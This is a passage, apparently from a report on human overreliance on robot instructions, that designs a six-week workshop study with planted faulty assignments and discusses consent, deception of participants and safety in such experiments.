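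An effect found in a small sample can also disappear in a larger one. *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (2023) cites research on whether people trust a robot more when they are involved in its actions. The first result was statistically significant but failed to replicate with a larger sample.

### A six-week study in the pump workshop

A study of the pump robot could compare three groups of fitters, who would get their assignments from the robot, a phone, or a human dispatcher. The same software would choose all the assignments, and the dispatcher would read them from a script. At the correlation assumed above, 40 fitters per group would be enough to detect a difference between the robot and phone groups if the false acceptance rate were 11% in one and 22% in the other.

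Each fitter would receive 50 test assignments a week for six weeks. At first, 90% would be correct. For half of each group, accuracy would drop to 60% in weeks three and four and then recover. For the other half, it would drop in weeks five and six. Each fitter would face 40 bad assignments during the drop. If false acceptance rose after the drop in both halves, it would be hard to attribute the change to the fitters getting used to the job.

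Every bad assignment should come with evidence that a fitter could find, such as a note or a gauge reading. Some presses with good assignments should also have notes, so that fitters can't identify a bad assignment just by seeing a note. The fitters would do another ten similar jobs a week without instructions, to measure how often they choose the right bench by themselves.

Workers could refuse an assignment by pressing a button, without losing pay or being reported to a supervisor. A small bonus for correctly fitted bearings would give them a reason to be careful. At the end of each week, an interviewer would show them a mix of their good and bad assignments and ask which bench they had thought was right. Their answers would help separate overreliance from compliance.

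Before collecting data, the researchers should preregister their main comparison, which is between false acceptance of the robot's instructions and of the phone's during the two weeks of lower accuracy. They should also specify how they will measure false rejection, lost time and the fitters' performance without instructions, and whom they will exclude. Otherwise they could report only the most striking of many analyses, which *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) calls specification search.

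Planted errors must be harmless and reversible. Researchers could make a working press display a false gauge reading, keep its force within safe limits and hold every pump until an inspector has checked its bearings. No planted error should involve a guard, an alarm or any other safety device. An independent safety officer should know about every planted error and be able to stop the study, because a real fault might occur at the same time.

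This experiment would be expensive. With 120 fitters, it would include 7,200 bad assignments. If the fitters accepted 22% of them and each mistake took ten minutes to correct, the company would lose 264 hours of work. Fitters also talk, so news of a bad assignment could spread between groups. Assigning whole shifts or sites to each condition would reduce this problem but require more people, since colleagues tend to behave alike. A company might reasonably start with a smaller pilot to estimate the correlation in colleagues' behavior and check that the planted errors are believable.

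### Deceiving and endangering participants

Researchers often withhold information from participants because people who know that an instruction is wrong will refuse it. But participants don't always need to believe that the robot is reliable. In the 2024 experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, people knew that the robot's advice could be wrong, and many followed it anyway. The pump company could tell fitters that some assignments will contain harmless errors without saying which ones or when. The fitters would then know what kind of experiment they had joined. The warning might make them more careful than usual, so the study could underestimate overreliance.

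Consent is harder to give freely when an employer is involved, because a fitter may worry that her supervisor will think badly of her if she declines. Independent researchers should therefore recruit the participants and keep their individual results from the company. Fitters should be able to withdraw without explaining why or telling their supervisor. Afterwards, the researchers should explain which errors they planted and correct any impression that accepting them showed incompetence.

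Virtual reality removes most of the physical danger but can still cause distress. In the crisis testbed, a participant sees someone shot dead and a window shatter beside her. The researchers mentioned possible life-threatening emergencies when they obtained consent. This was an important precaution, though it may have made the emergency less surprising. For scenes this violent, researchers should also screen out people they could especially harm, let participants stop at any time and offer support afterwards. A suit that causes pain needs separate, explicit consent and a limit that participants set themselves.

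A staged emergency can also endanger people after the experiment is over. Wagner notes that many people already ignore alarms because they assume they are false. If a company fakes a fire to test its robot and then tells everyone, its workers may be slower to leave when a fire is real. For most questions about work assignments, it would be enough to have the robot send a worker to a badly chosen bench, where following the instruction leads to a small loss of pay.
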